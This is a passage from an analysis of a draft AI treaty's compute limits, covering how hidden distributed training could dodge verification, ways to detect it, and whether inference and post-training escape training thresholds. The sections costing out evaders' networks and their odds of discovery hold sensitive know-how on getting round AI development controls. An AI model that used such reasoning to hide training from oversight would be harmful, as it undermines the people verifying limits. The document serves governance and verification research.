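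If Heim and Pilz are right that only about a dozen companies matter at the frontier, governments can track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already record how much their customers use, and Transformer suggests that they could share this information to catch a customer who splits a run among several providers. This is a strong reply to Ball's original scenario of rented computing power, but a much weaker one to Rahman's evader, who owns the chips and has no cloud provider to report the work. And far more than a dozen organizations could reach a limit as low as 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP.

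### How Rahman rates the countermeasures

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work if governments put them in place, and by the burden on everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
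| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments, not measurements, but the reasons for them are mostly convincing. A bandwidth cap low enough to hinder distributed training would also slow ordinary households' connections, and an evader could pay for a better one. Traffic analysis appears to favor the evader. The registry's rating is less certain than it appears in the table, because it includes location checks that today's chips cannot perform.

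None of the measures rates high against a state, partly because they depend so much on the state's cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its approval, and those that need rules about hardware. Satellites need little or no access, but they are of little use against small sites. Inspections need the state's approval, and registries and memory limits work only if the state enforces them at home.

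Auditors could also catch private evaders by their large purchases. Rahman's equivalent of Llama 3.1-405B needs $441 million of hardware, which a private buyer in a market economy would find very hard to hide. The two sites that break the MIRI draft's ban cost $1.6 million, which is much less conspicuous, and a government can pay from unpublished budgets.

### The limit on memory

The treaty draft now includes the memory limit because of Rahman's work. The original definition was based on computing speed alone, so it didn't account for chips that are slow but have a lot of memory. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips, in the 80 GB version, are slightly slower in total than sixteen H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory, more than three times as much. An evader would want that memory because it lets each site train a larger model, with less overtraining.

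Rahman estimates that the 1,280 GB limit that Scher and colleagues added in response cuts the largest model an unregistered site can train by itself from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader would have to divide anything larger among several sites. Few honest users would notice the change, since a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 GB.

According to Rahman's paper, the limit would raise the cost of the 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly 50% and force the evader to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The earlier MIRI post gives the same fivefold increase in sites but a near doubling of the cost for a "frontier-scale" model.

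Neither cost figure fits with five times as many sites. At Rahman's prices, a site with sixteen H100s costs about $810,000, and one with sixteen of the larger-memory GH200 chips, which the 34-site run uses, costs about $900,000. Five times as many of the cheaper sites would therefore cost about four and a half times as much. The paper probably measures the two increases differently, holding the quality of the model constant for the fivefold increase but using 10²⁵ FLOP, before the penalty for overtraining, for the 50% increase. If so, an evader who cares about the quality of the model would lose considerably more from the amendment than the 50% figure suggests.

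The amendment does not affect the cheapest violation, however. Rahman's 10²⁴ FLOP run uses two sites with sixteen H100s each, so each site is exactly at the new memory limit. The amendment makes it harder to go far past the treaty's ban but does not stop someone from slightly exceeding it. It also leaves Rahman's two largest runs unchanged, because their sites have sixteen H100s each.

### More sites, more witnesses

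Forcing an evader to use more sites may be valuable mainly because more people have to work on them. Someone has to buy and install the hardware at each site and repair it when it breaks. Rahman calculates from Meta's experience that a large training run has about one hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, the 34-site run would have about 190 failures in two years, and the 4,706-site run about 36 every day. Operators can fix some of these remotely, but a large network would still need many technicians.

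Suppose that each site has an independent chance r of exposing the operation before the run ends. With n sites, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 2%, the chance of discovery is 4% with two sites, 50% with 34 and 97% with 170, which is five times 34. The amendment would then raise the chance from 50% to 97% for a model of the same quality. But this formula assumes that finding one site exposes the whole network, which is optimistic if a technician has seen only one lawful-looking room of sixteen chips.

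The MIRI post is too confident that such a network would be found. It describes tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and says the evader could never guarantee that all the technicians would keep quiet. The largest run in Rahman's own results has only 4,706 sites, and the run that breaks the treaty's ban has two. The argument therefore hardly applies to an evader who wants slightly more than the treaty permits, though it works well for one who wants to approach today's frontier.

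A good whistleblower program would raise r. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) defines such a program as a central office that receives and investigates tips and offers whistleblowers incentives such as money or protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's well-known program pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed a bill that would do something similar for illegal exports of AI chips, and Rahman proposes a parallel program for unauthorized training. These programs need no new technology and would work for chips already in use. But *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* notes that economists who try to design the ideal program have said little about why people come forward.

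Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet regularly with employees in person. An employee could read the employer's declarations on a computer and report whether they were true, while representatives of both sides sat in the room but could not see the screen. The employer could not tell who had reported a violation. To discourage false accusations, the program would pay rewards only after a report was independently confirmed.

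The people who might know about a violation include suppliers, builders, accountants and lawyers as well as AI researchers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that AI could take over much of the engineering, leaving fewer potential witnesses, but they expect people to still do work such as maintaining data centers. That is the work a distributed network needs most. They add that if someone trained a dangerous model on thousands of consumer devices, methods that track AI chips would fail, but the number of accomplices would still make leaks likely.

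### When the evader is a state

A state can choose people it trusts, keep them under surveillance and punish anyone who talks. This makes r in the formula much smaller. At 0.1% per site, the chance of discovery is only 3% with 34 sites and 16% with 170. The sites' chances of being discovered also stop being independent, because the same security service protects them all. This is why Rahman rates whistleblower programs high against private evaders and low against states. One country's program has no authority to protect a witness in another, and the meetings Baker and colleagues propose need the suspected government's consent.

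Challenge inspections, which take place at short notice at suspected sites, do not rely on an insider speaking up. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia carried out 18 such inspections a year at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. At that rate, if 34 sites were spread among a million ordinary commercial buildings, two years of random inspections would have about a one in 800 chance of finding any of them, so inspectors would need a tip first. A site they find may contain evidence that leads to the others, but Rahman advises inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time, because training with the newest methods can continue after losing a few.

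The treaty draft may also make it hard to inspect the countries that matter most. Its Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, must approve challenge inspections, and its proactive decisions require consensus. Read literally, this appears to let either country block an inspection of its own territory. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation, as they do with nuclear materials. But a refusal would only raise suspicion, and the other country would still have to decide what to do without having seen the site.

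Finding a network hidden by a state therefore depends heavily on ordinary espionage. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services instead of discovering them itself. Baker and colleagues expect the United States and China to watch each other closely under any treaty, with smaller countries relying on the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates intelligence from human sources as highly feasible within a year, well ahead of most technical methods. Public research cannot establish how often espionage would find a few dozen rooms of chips in a country determined to hide them.

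## How far can more computation at the time of use replace training?

The MIRI draft treaty does not count inference, so a developer who relies on inference does not need to hide a network of computers. The treaty fails if extra inference can make a lawful model as dangerous as the models it forbids.

### How extra inference produces better answers

A language model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, about two operations per parameter, so it has to produce more tokens to put more computation into a problem. A reasoning model such as o1 does this by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Each new token can build on the steps already written, so the model can split a problem into parts, detect a mistake and try another approach.

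The user can also run the model many times and choose among the answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. The extra attempts only help if something can pick out the right answer. A computer can check a program by running it, or a formal proof by going through it line by line. Nobody can check a business plan that way, and taking the most common answer is unreliable when most attempts fail.

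Agents combine these methods. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a web browser. Several agents can work in parallel on different parts of a task or check each other's results.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Nvidia entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students. For each problem, three versions of Nvidia's model Nemotron 3 Ultra together wrote 384 attempted proofs. Two of the versions then judged every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if all sixteen judgments were favorable. If no proof passed, the models revised the best sixteen using the criticisms, for up to eight rounds. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) gives the reason for working in rounds. A model can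 spend most of a single answer finding a promising approach and have too little room left to close the gaps in the proof.

The system scored 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal, and used 2.31 billion tokens. Making more attempts contributed little by itself. On thirty practice problems, doubling one version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised the score from 135 to 139 out of 210. A different version scored 159 with 64 attempts and about the same number of tokens. The system's own judges scored its six proofs about two points higher in total than the official graders did, entirely because they overrated two proofs that had earned one point each.

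### Ord's case against training thresholds

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of computation. Counting in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), it is

effective training = pretraining + 0.7 × extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference gains the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training computation. It would then perform about as well as a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, although its training is far below the European and Californian thresholds. Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, but these are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that a single model keeps improving over that range. Ord also warns that many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which no amount of extra inference helps.

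The cost of extra inference also recurs with every use, unlike the cost of training. If a model needs a hundred times as much inference per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Ord therefore expects that the first AI systems to match human workers could cost more than the workers do. Stolen or freely downloaded parameters would also be worth less to anyone who wanted to use them at scale. Someone who needed only a few answers, however, could afford to spend 100,000 times the usual amount on each.

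In February 2025, Ord wrote of inference "breaking" the strategy of governing by compute thresholds. The revised version from October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), says only that inference would complicate that strategy. It adds that models with a lot of training also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be above the thresholds. This is a good defense of a law meant to single out the most capable models, but a weaker defense of a treaty meant to keep every new model below a dangerous level, because a model can be dangerous without being the most capable.

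One of Ord's suggested repairs is a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them make good use of long reasoning. The MIRI draft already bans all new training above that figure, so in effect it applies the lower threshold to all new models.

*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, calls the problem "threshold decoupling". Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. This shows that a model well below the EU's threshold can equal a leading one. It is weaker evidence that inference replaced training, because o1 also reasons at length. R1 also used three and a half times as much training compute as the MIRI draft would allow.

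Caparelli Piochi identifies two further gaps, both in safety testing. Evaluators who test a model at one inference budget can miss what it does with a larger one, and they often cannot see the model's reasoning or trust that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest budget a user can set, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep records of the reasoning in high-risk uses. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that neither the European threshold nor the former American one attaches any duty to inference, and concludes that such thresholds are useful for a first screening but insufficient alone.

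### The exchange rate between training and inference

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated this trade-off in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They compared several techniques, including repeated attempts and step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* recounts their rule of thumb that each technique could save about one order of magnitude of computation in either training or inference. Saving that much training would take one to two orders of magnitude more inference. They expected much larger savings where a computer can check answers with little computation. In those cases, six orders of magnitude more inference might replace three of training.

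In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written during a fellowship at MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested whether more computation at the time of use can replace training in recent models. He used published results from the testing company Artificial Analysis on four tests of science, mathematics, expert knowledge and long documents. He grouped the runs by the number of tokens the models produced and averaged the ten best scores in each group. Scores rose with more tokens at first, but the gains shrank and eventually stopped. This happened with models from every half-year he examined, although newer models plateaued at higher token counts. At any given number of tokens, models with more training scored higher.

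Ruiloba Portilla's clearest example comes from GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. He calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, a difference of 1.2 orders of magnitude.

Even that figure, which counts tokens rather than FLOP, overstates the extra computation if the model with less training is also smaller. Developers who want the most from their training computation increase parameters and text in equal proportion, so ten times the training means about 3.2 times the parameters. Each token from the smaller model then takes less than a third of the computation, so fourteen times as many tokens would require only about 4.5 times as much, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. If the two models are the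 same size in use, the factor stays at fourteen. Either way, this example is at least as favorable to Ord's argument as his own rule, under which a tenfold saving in training takes 27 times as much inference.

The example is imperfect because its models come from different companies and dates, and so differ in more than their training computation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b are a better comparison because OpenAI released them on the same day. Epoch AI estimates that they took 5.5 × 10²³ and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the MIRI draft's ban would cover only the larger one. When both models used the same number of tokens, the larger one scored higher on every test.

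How much each model gained from more tokens depended on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same relative increase in tokens. On τ²-bench, which tests agents, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally gained more on harder tests. The smaller model got the least out of thinking longer on hard, long tasks, which suggests the opposite of Ruiloba Portilla's conclusion that inference replaces training best on such tasks. These estimates of the gains are rough because each model had only two or three reasoning settings.

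Ruiloba Portilla thinks Ord's argument about deployed models has been weakened, and the data support him when a model gives a single long answer. But he acknowledges that the data don't cover making repeated attempts and selecting among them, the method Nvidia's system used to win its medal.

### Harder tests and longer tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of much larger budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers let leading models work far longer than testers usually allow and submit answers repeatedly. In half of the runs on the five tests below, they told the model whether each answer was right.

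| Test | Usual limit, tokens per task | New limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

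The programming tests already had generous limits, so their small gains don't mean much. The result for medical advice is more informative, since using six hundred times as many tokens made almost no difference. Models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The gains in mathematics are uncertain because the sample had only twelve problems and the models varied widely. The scoring also credits a model if any of its submissions is right, which overstates the benefit of extra inference when nobody can tell which submission is right.

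Computer hacking is a more worrying case, because a program can usually check whether an attack has worked. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of the longest tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

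But better models brought a larger improvement than longer runs did. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the attack's 32 steps. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens. This suggests that limiting training would also limit what inference can add, though newer models have better algorithms and post-training as well as more training computation.

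Two other results show that the benefit of extra computation depends heavily on the task. *TasteVal* (2026) tests models' judgment in running AI experiments. With enough extra reasoning, Anthropic's Opus 5.0 did about as well as its successor, Opus 5.5, but cost 42% more in total. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) asks agents to organize scattered information. For the one system it tested with extra computation, neither a higher reasoning setting nor combining three runs raised the average score. Using the answer key to pick the best of the three runs would have added 4.5 points, so the system produced better answers but could not identify them.

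### A gold medal below the limit

A small model from Nvidia gives some idea of what a model trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP can do, which none of these tests was designed to measure. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model that uses 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, its pretraining took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the MIRI draft's limit, so post-training would have to more than double the total to reach it.

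Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, gave the base model new post-training and had it write, check and revise proofs in repeated rounds. It scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 Olympiad and solved five of the six problems, as many as the best systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had solved in July 2025. A former gold medalist graded all but one of the proofs, and a language model graded the other. The treaty's limit on computation would permit this model, which reached that level eight months after the leading companies first did.

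The model is much weaker on other tasks, scoring 18% on Humanity's Last Exam and 21% on TerminalBench, below another model of similar size. It had also learned from hundreds of thousands of proofs and checks written by a far larger model, so its performance isn't due to inference alone. (The next section covers the separate problems that training on another model's output raises for a limit.) Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP keeps models below the frontier at every task. Long inference can apparently make up for a great deal of training when a model can check its own work.

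### Serving the model to millions of people

A worked example shows what such gains would require. Training a model with 16 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit. Each token the model produces then takes 3.2 × 10¹⁰ operations. The example assumes that an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens and that an H100 produces 1,000 tokens per second, which uses about 3% of its rated speed. The second column applies Ord's rule.

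| Tokens per task | Comparable training (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 million tasks a day | Time for 1,000 tasks on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.6 × 10²³ | 1,200 | 1 minute |
| 10,000 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 12,000 | 10 minutes |
| 100,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 116,000 | 1.7 hours |
| 10 million | 6 × 10²⁶ | 11.6 million | 7 days |

The estimate in the second row is fairly safe because it is conservative relative to Ruiloba Portilla's data. The third would make the model equivalent to one trained with about as much computation as GPT-4, which is plausible for some tasks. The last row is Ord's example, and nobody has shown that a model this small can make use of so many tokens outside a narrow range of problems. Epoch AI finds that the trade-off holds only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude.

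At 100,000 tokens per task, the service would need about as many chips as the largest of the hidden data centers considered earlier, and every three days it would use as much computation as the whole training run. At 10 million tokens, it would occupy about three-quarters of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had counted worldwide. These figures may well be too low. Nvidia's Olympiad system, using a model with 55 billion active parameters, produced about 134 tokens per second on each chip. Adjusted for model size and chip speed, that rate becomes roughly 200 tokens per second, and the service would need five times as many chips. A commercial service could get more tokens per second from each chip by handling many users' requests together.

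A developer who expects heavy use can also plan for it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) counts the computation for repeated attempts as well as for training, and finds that the best choice shifts to smaller models trained on much more text. A limit on total training computation doesn't prevent this shift, because an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens would use the same training computation as the model in the example, but half as much computation per token when used.

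The cost of reaching a given level of capability also falls over time, by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. If costs kept falling at the estimated rate, the example that needs 116,000 chips would need between 1,200 and 4,600 after two years. But much of the decline comes from better chips, better algorithms and small models that learn from large ones. The MIRI draft would restrict research on algorithms, and its ban on large training runs would leave fewer new large models to learn from, so costs would probably fall more slowly under the treaty.

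### When a few answers are enough

Some dangerous uses don't require millions of users, which is a problem for the treaty. Ord's example is someone seeking the knowledge to obtain chemical or biological weapons, who would want excellent answers to a few questions. This takes little hardware, as the last column of the table shows. Sixteen H100s, which the MIRI draft lets anyone own without registering, could use 10 million tokens on each of a thousand tasks within a week. Together, the tasks would take one three-thousandth of the computation used to train the model.

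The compute needed for inference is hardly an obstacle for such a user. AISI finds that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so a task that would take a person a week needs billions of tokens. In the example, a billion tokens would occupy sixteen H100s for about 17 hours. If anything protects the public, it is that a model with so little training may go off track long before it has made good use of a billion tokens. The evidence on that is mixed. Weaker models gain less from long runs at hacking, yet a very small model won gold at mathematics. Some dangerous work also depends on laboratory skill or on knowledge that nobody can check by running a program, and longer reasoning has helped least with such problems.

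Automated AI research is harder to classify. A research program would need many agents working continuously, as well as chips for their experiments, so a thousand clever answers would not be enough. This looks more like wide deployment. If a treaty also covered large inference sites, inspectors would have some chance of noticing such a program, depending on how well they can monitor inference.

A misuser could also run a larger model that is already public and better than one trained just under the limit. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which anyone can download, uses 55 billion parameters for each token. Its training would have passed 10²⁴ FLOP after three trillion tokens, an eighth of the number its much smaller relative was trained on. Its 550 billion parameters take up 1,100 GB at 16 bits each, so they would just fit in the memory of an unregistered cluster. The four complete Olympiad proofs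 took about 610 chip-hours to find, which would be three or four days' work for sixteen H100s.

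## Does moving computation into post-training escape a limit on training?

Developers can also use long reasoning to improve a model, by training it on its own best answers. That changes the parameters, so the MIRI draft counts it as training, and a developer does not escape the limit just by moving computation from pretraining to post-training. A rule that counted only pretraining would miss a lot of training. Even a rule that counts both is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread over many sites than pretraining and consists largely of inference.

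### Generating, scoring, updating

Reinforcement learning on a language model repeats the same four steps:

1. The model attempts each problem in a batch several times.
2. A grader scores the attempts, for example by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running a program against tests.
3. The training software compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. It shifts the parameters to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.
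4. The machines that generate attempts load the new parameters and start on the next batch.

In the simplest version, the weight of an attempt is its score r minus the average score of its group:

A = r − r̄

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance of such a useless group is

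p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

At p = 2% this is 72%, so the model has to produce three or four groups to get a useful one. At 0.5% it has to produce thirteen. Harder problems therefore need much more inference for each update.

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If developers trained on every attempt the model generated, generation would be a quarter of the computation. Its share is higher when they discard some attempts. Generation also takes a larger share of chip time than of computation, because the model generates tokens one at a time and the chips spend much of that time reading parameters from memory. In *MemComposer* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, generating attempts and simulating the environment took 69 to 91% of each step's time.

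### INTELLECT-2

The machines that generate attempts don't have to communicate with each other. They download parameters and send back text, which is tiny by comparison. They can also use slightly outdated parameters, since a correct solution from an earlier version of the model is still worth learning from.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test of post-training over the internet. Prime Intellect, the startup behind INTELLECT-1, took QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it further on 285,000 mathematics and programming problems. More than 800 contributed machines, by Epoch AI's count, generated attempts at these problems, while a trusted central cluster updated the parameters.

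In each round, the contributors produced 16 attempts at each of 256 problems. Sending the new parameters (62 GB) to the contributors took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mbit/s. The central cluster needed about 22 minutes to train on a round. Because the contributors used parameters that were two or more rounds old, generation, transfer and training could happen at once, and the cluster was rarely idle. In a preliminary test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using parameters up to four rounds old did not slow learning.

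Jaghouar and colleagues report that the contributors did about four times as much computation as the central cluster. It is unclear whether this ratio compares operations performed or the capacity of the machines, which matters for a rule that counts FLOP. By the usual formulas, four times the operations would mean generating about twelve tokens for every token used in training, which seems high even with heavy filtering.

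The training improved QwQ-32B only slightly. Its score rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on the 2024 problems of a mathematics competition, and from 64.8% to 64.9% on the 2025 problems. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gain to the extensive reinforcement learning that QwQ-32B had already received. The run also used little compute. Even if the cluster had finished a round every 22 minutes for the full two weeks of experiments, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, the updates would have taken about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Adding four times as much for generation brings the total to less than 4 × 10²² FLOP, under half of the MIRI draft's cap on post-training.

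### How far the machines can be spread out

Later work has greatly reduced the data that each machine must download. In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that a step of reinforcement learning changes only 1 to 3% of the parameters stored on the machines that generate attempts. The adjustments are much smaller than in pretraining, and these machines store parameters at 16 bits, which is too coarse to register most of the adjustments. The trainer can therefore send only the numbers that changed, without losing any information. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this made transfers 79 times smaller. With machines in up to four regions of the world, training ran within 9% of the speed of a single data center. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that transfers were more than 100 times smaller in a live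 run over the public internet.

The coding company Cursor used a similar method on a far larger model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, using chips in three regions and generating attempts in both the United States and Europe. Sending the whole model at 16 bits per parameter would take 46 hours over a 100 Mbit/s connection. Cursor's updates were a "handful of gigabytes", and five gigabytes would take under seven minutes over the same connection.

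INTELLECT-2's test implies more certainty than there is about how outdated the parameters can be. Ruan and colleagues allow a lag of one step and say that longer lags reduce quality. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that old attempts can make the updates noisier, and proposes weighting those attempts to limit the damage. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) points out that some methods need attempts from the current model and tolerate little lag. Faster transfers help with all of these problems, so I expect lag to limit efficiency more than feasibility.

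Updating the parameters is harder to spread across sites than generating attempts. At 8 bits per parameter, Cursor's model takes 1,040 GB of memory, just within the MIRI draft's limit for unregistered sites. Training it with the usual optimizer would take about 12,500 GB, so unless the developer also divided the training, inspectors would still have a large site to look for. Training a model with 32 billion parameters takes only about 384 GB, so a single unregistered site could do it.

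Honest developers also have reasons to let generation and training overlap. *DORA* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a system of this kind that ran on thousands of chips and trained a model with about 500 billion parameters. It was designed to stop a few very long attempts from holding up all the others. Companies with enough chips in one place still seem to prefer using them there. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, in a centralized setting, according to Epoch AI. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that the model beat the original developer's post-trained version of the same base model on every test. In December 2025, Epoch AI still listed INTELLECT-2 as the largest decentralized run of reinforcement learning. Cursor's run was larger, but companies supplied all the machines.

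### How much training is now post-training?

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training drove 18 months of improvement. A cap that applied only to pretraining would have allowed all of that progress.

SemiAnalysis has also estimated how OpenAI and Anthropic together divide their computation, and *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces the figures. Between early 2024 and late 2026, post-training rose from 5% of the total to 55%, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. The most recent quarters are projections. Counting only pretraining and post-training, and excluding other uses such as serving customers, post-training now accounts for almost nine-tenths. The newsletter Signal to Noise gives 80% for frontier models but doesn't explain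 the figure. Both shares are far above the 10 to 20% that industry observers gave in mid-2025.

An inspector cannot use these shares to predict the share for a particular model. Company totals include experiments, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that experiments and other research work cost more than the final runs. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20% of their rated speed in reinforcement learning, against 15 to 35% in pretraining, so if SemiAnalysis measured chip time, post-training's share of FLOP would be lower than SemiAnalysis estimated.

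### Could a model train its own successor?

Ord's second argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* concerns inference during training. A developer could let a model reason at great length, keep only its best proofs, programs or essays, and train the next model on them. In the simplest case, this supplies more good text for pretraining. The more worrying case is a loop called iterated distillation and amplification. The developer gets better answers from a model by giving it more inference (amplification), trains a model to produce those answers directly, without the long reasoning (distillation), and then repeats the cycle with the improved model.

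DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Its network estimated which moves in a position were promising and who would win. A search program ran the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which made its play much stronger. Using this search, the program played 25,000 games against itself. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had favored and the results of the games, and repeated the process. Within three days, the program could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

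After 40 days, the program had an estimated rating of 5,185, while the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. So the loop made the network strong even without search, but most of the program's superhuman strength still depended on search during play. A language model trained this way might also still need long reasoning for its best work.

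Go also has the advantage that every game ends with a clear winner. Mathematics and programming come close to this, but most other work does not. Ord says it is not at all clear that the loop would work for language models. It could level off quickly, require ever larger models or take years of engineering. According to Epoch AI, he has since argued that reinforcement learning is approaching its limits.

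Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of the loop in public data and found conditions that would favor it. Relative to the best size for their training computation, models have been shrinking by about 42% a year, and developers train them on correspondingly more text. Smaller models make generating data cheaper. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance has also fallen, by a median factor of 73 a year. That number is very uncertain, since another way of averaging his trends gives 32,000, which drops to 27 without one group of models that OpenAI's expensive o1 had skewed. He also cites Epoch AI's estimate that prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50.

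He acknowledges that his data do not show the loop itself. A company that simply wanted to serve customers at lower cost would also build small, cheap models, so the trends would look much the same without any loop.

Developers' accounts are more direct evidence, but only of parts of the cycle. Lambert describes a recipe that spread in 2026, in which a developer trains separate specialist models, for instance in mathematics and coding, and distills them into one. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra both used this recipe. It is one round of amplification and distillation, and there is no evidence that anyone has repeated it many times with growing gains.

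Whether many rounds would help depends partly on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Some researchers think it mainly makes a model choose solutions it could already find, in which case further rounds would soon stop helping. Cursor's results count against this, at least for coding. As training went on, its model improved both on average and in the best of several attempts, so it was solving problems that repeated attempts had not solved before. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports gains of five to six points on many tests from further training of Kimi K3, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2 gained much less from a similar starting point. Another round can therefore still improve a model, but neither result looks like the explosive growth that Ord had in mind.

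### What should count toward the limit?

Scher and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as training, so the computation used to generate attempts during such a run probably counts toward the limit. Computation that a model used to write text beforehand probably doesn't count, because writing the text changed no parameters.

The EU counts more kinds of computation as training. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the computation used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (data written by a model).

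Two hypothetical projects show how much this matters. In the first, a developer applies reinforcement learning to an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The model generates a trillion tokens, and the developer trains it on the most useful quarter of them. In the second, a developer trains a new model with 20 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. An older model, which uses 55 billion parameters per token, generated 2 trillion of those tokens.

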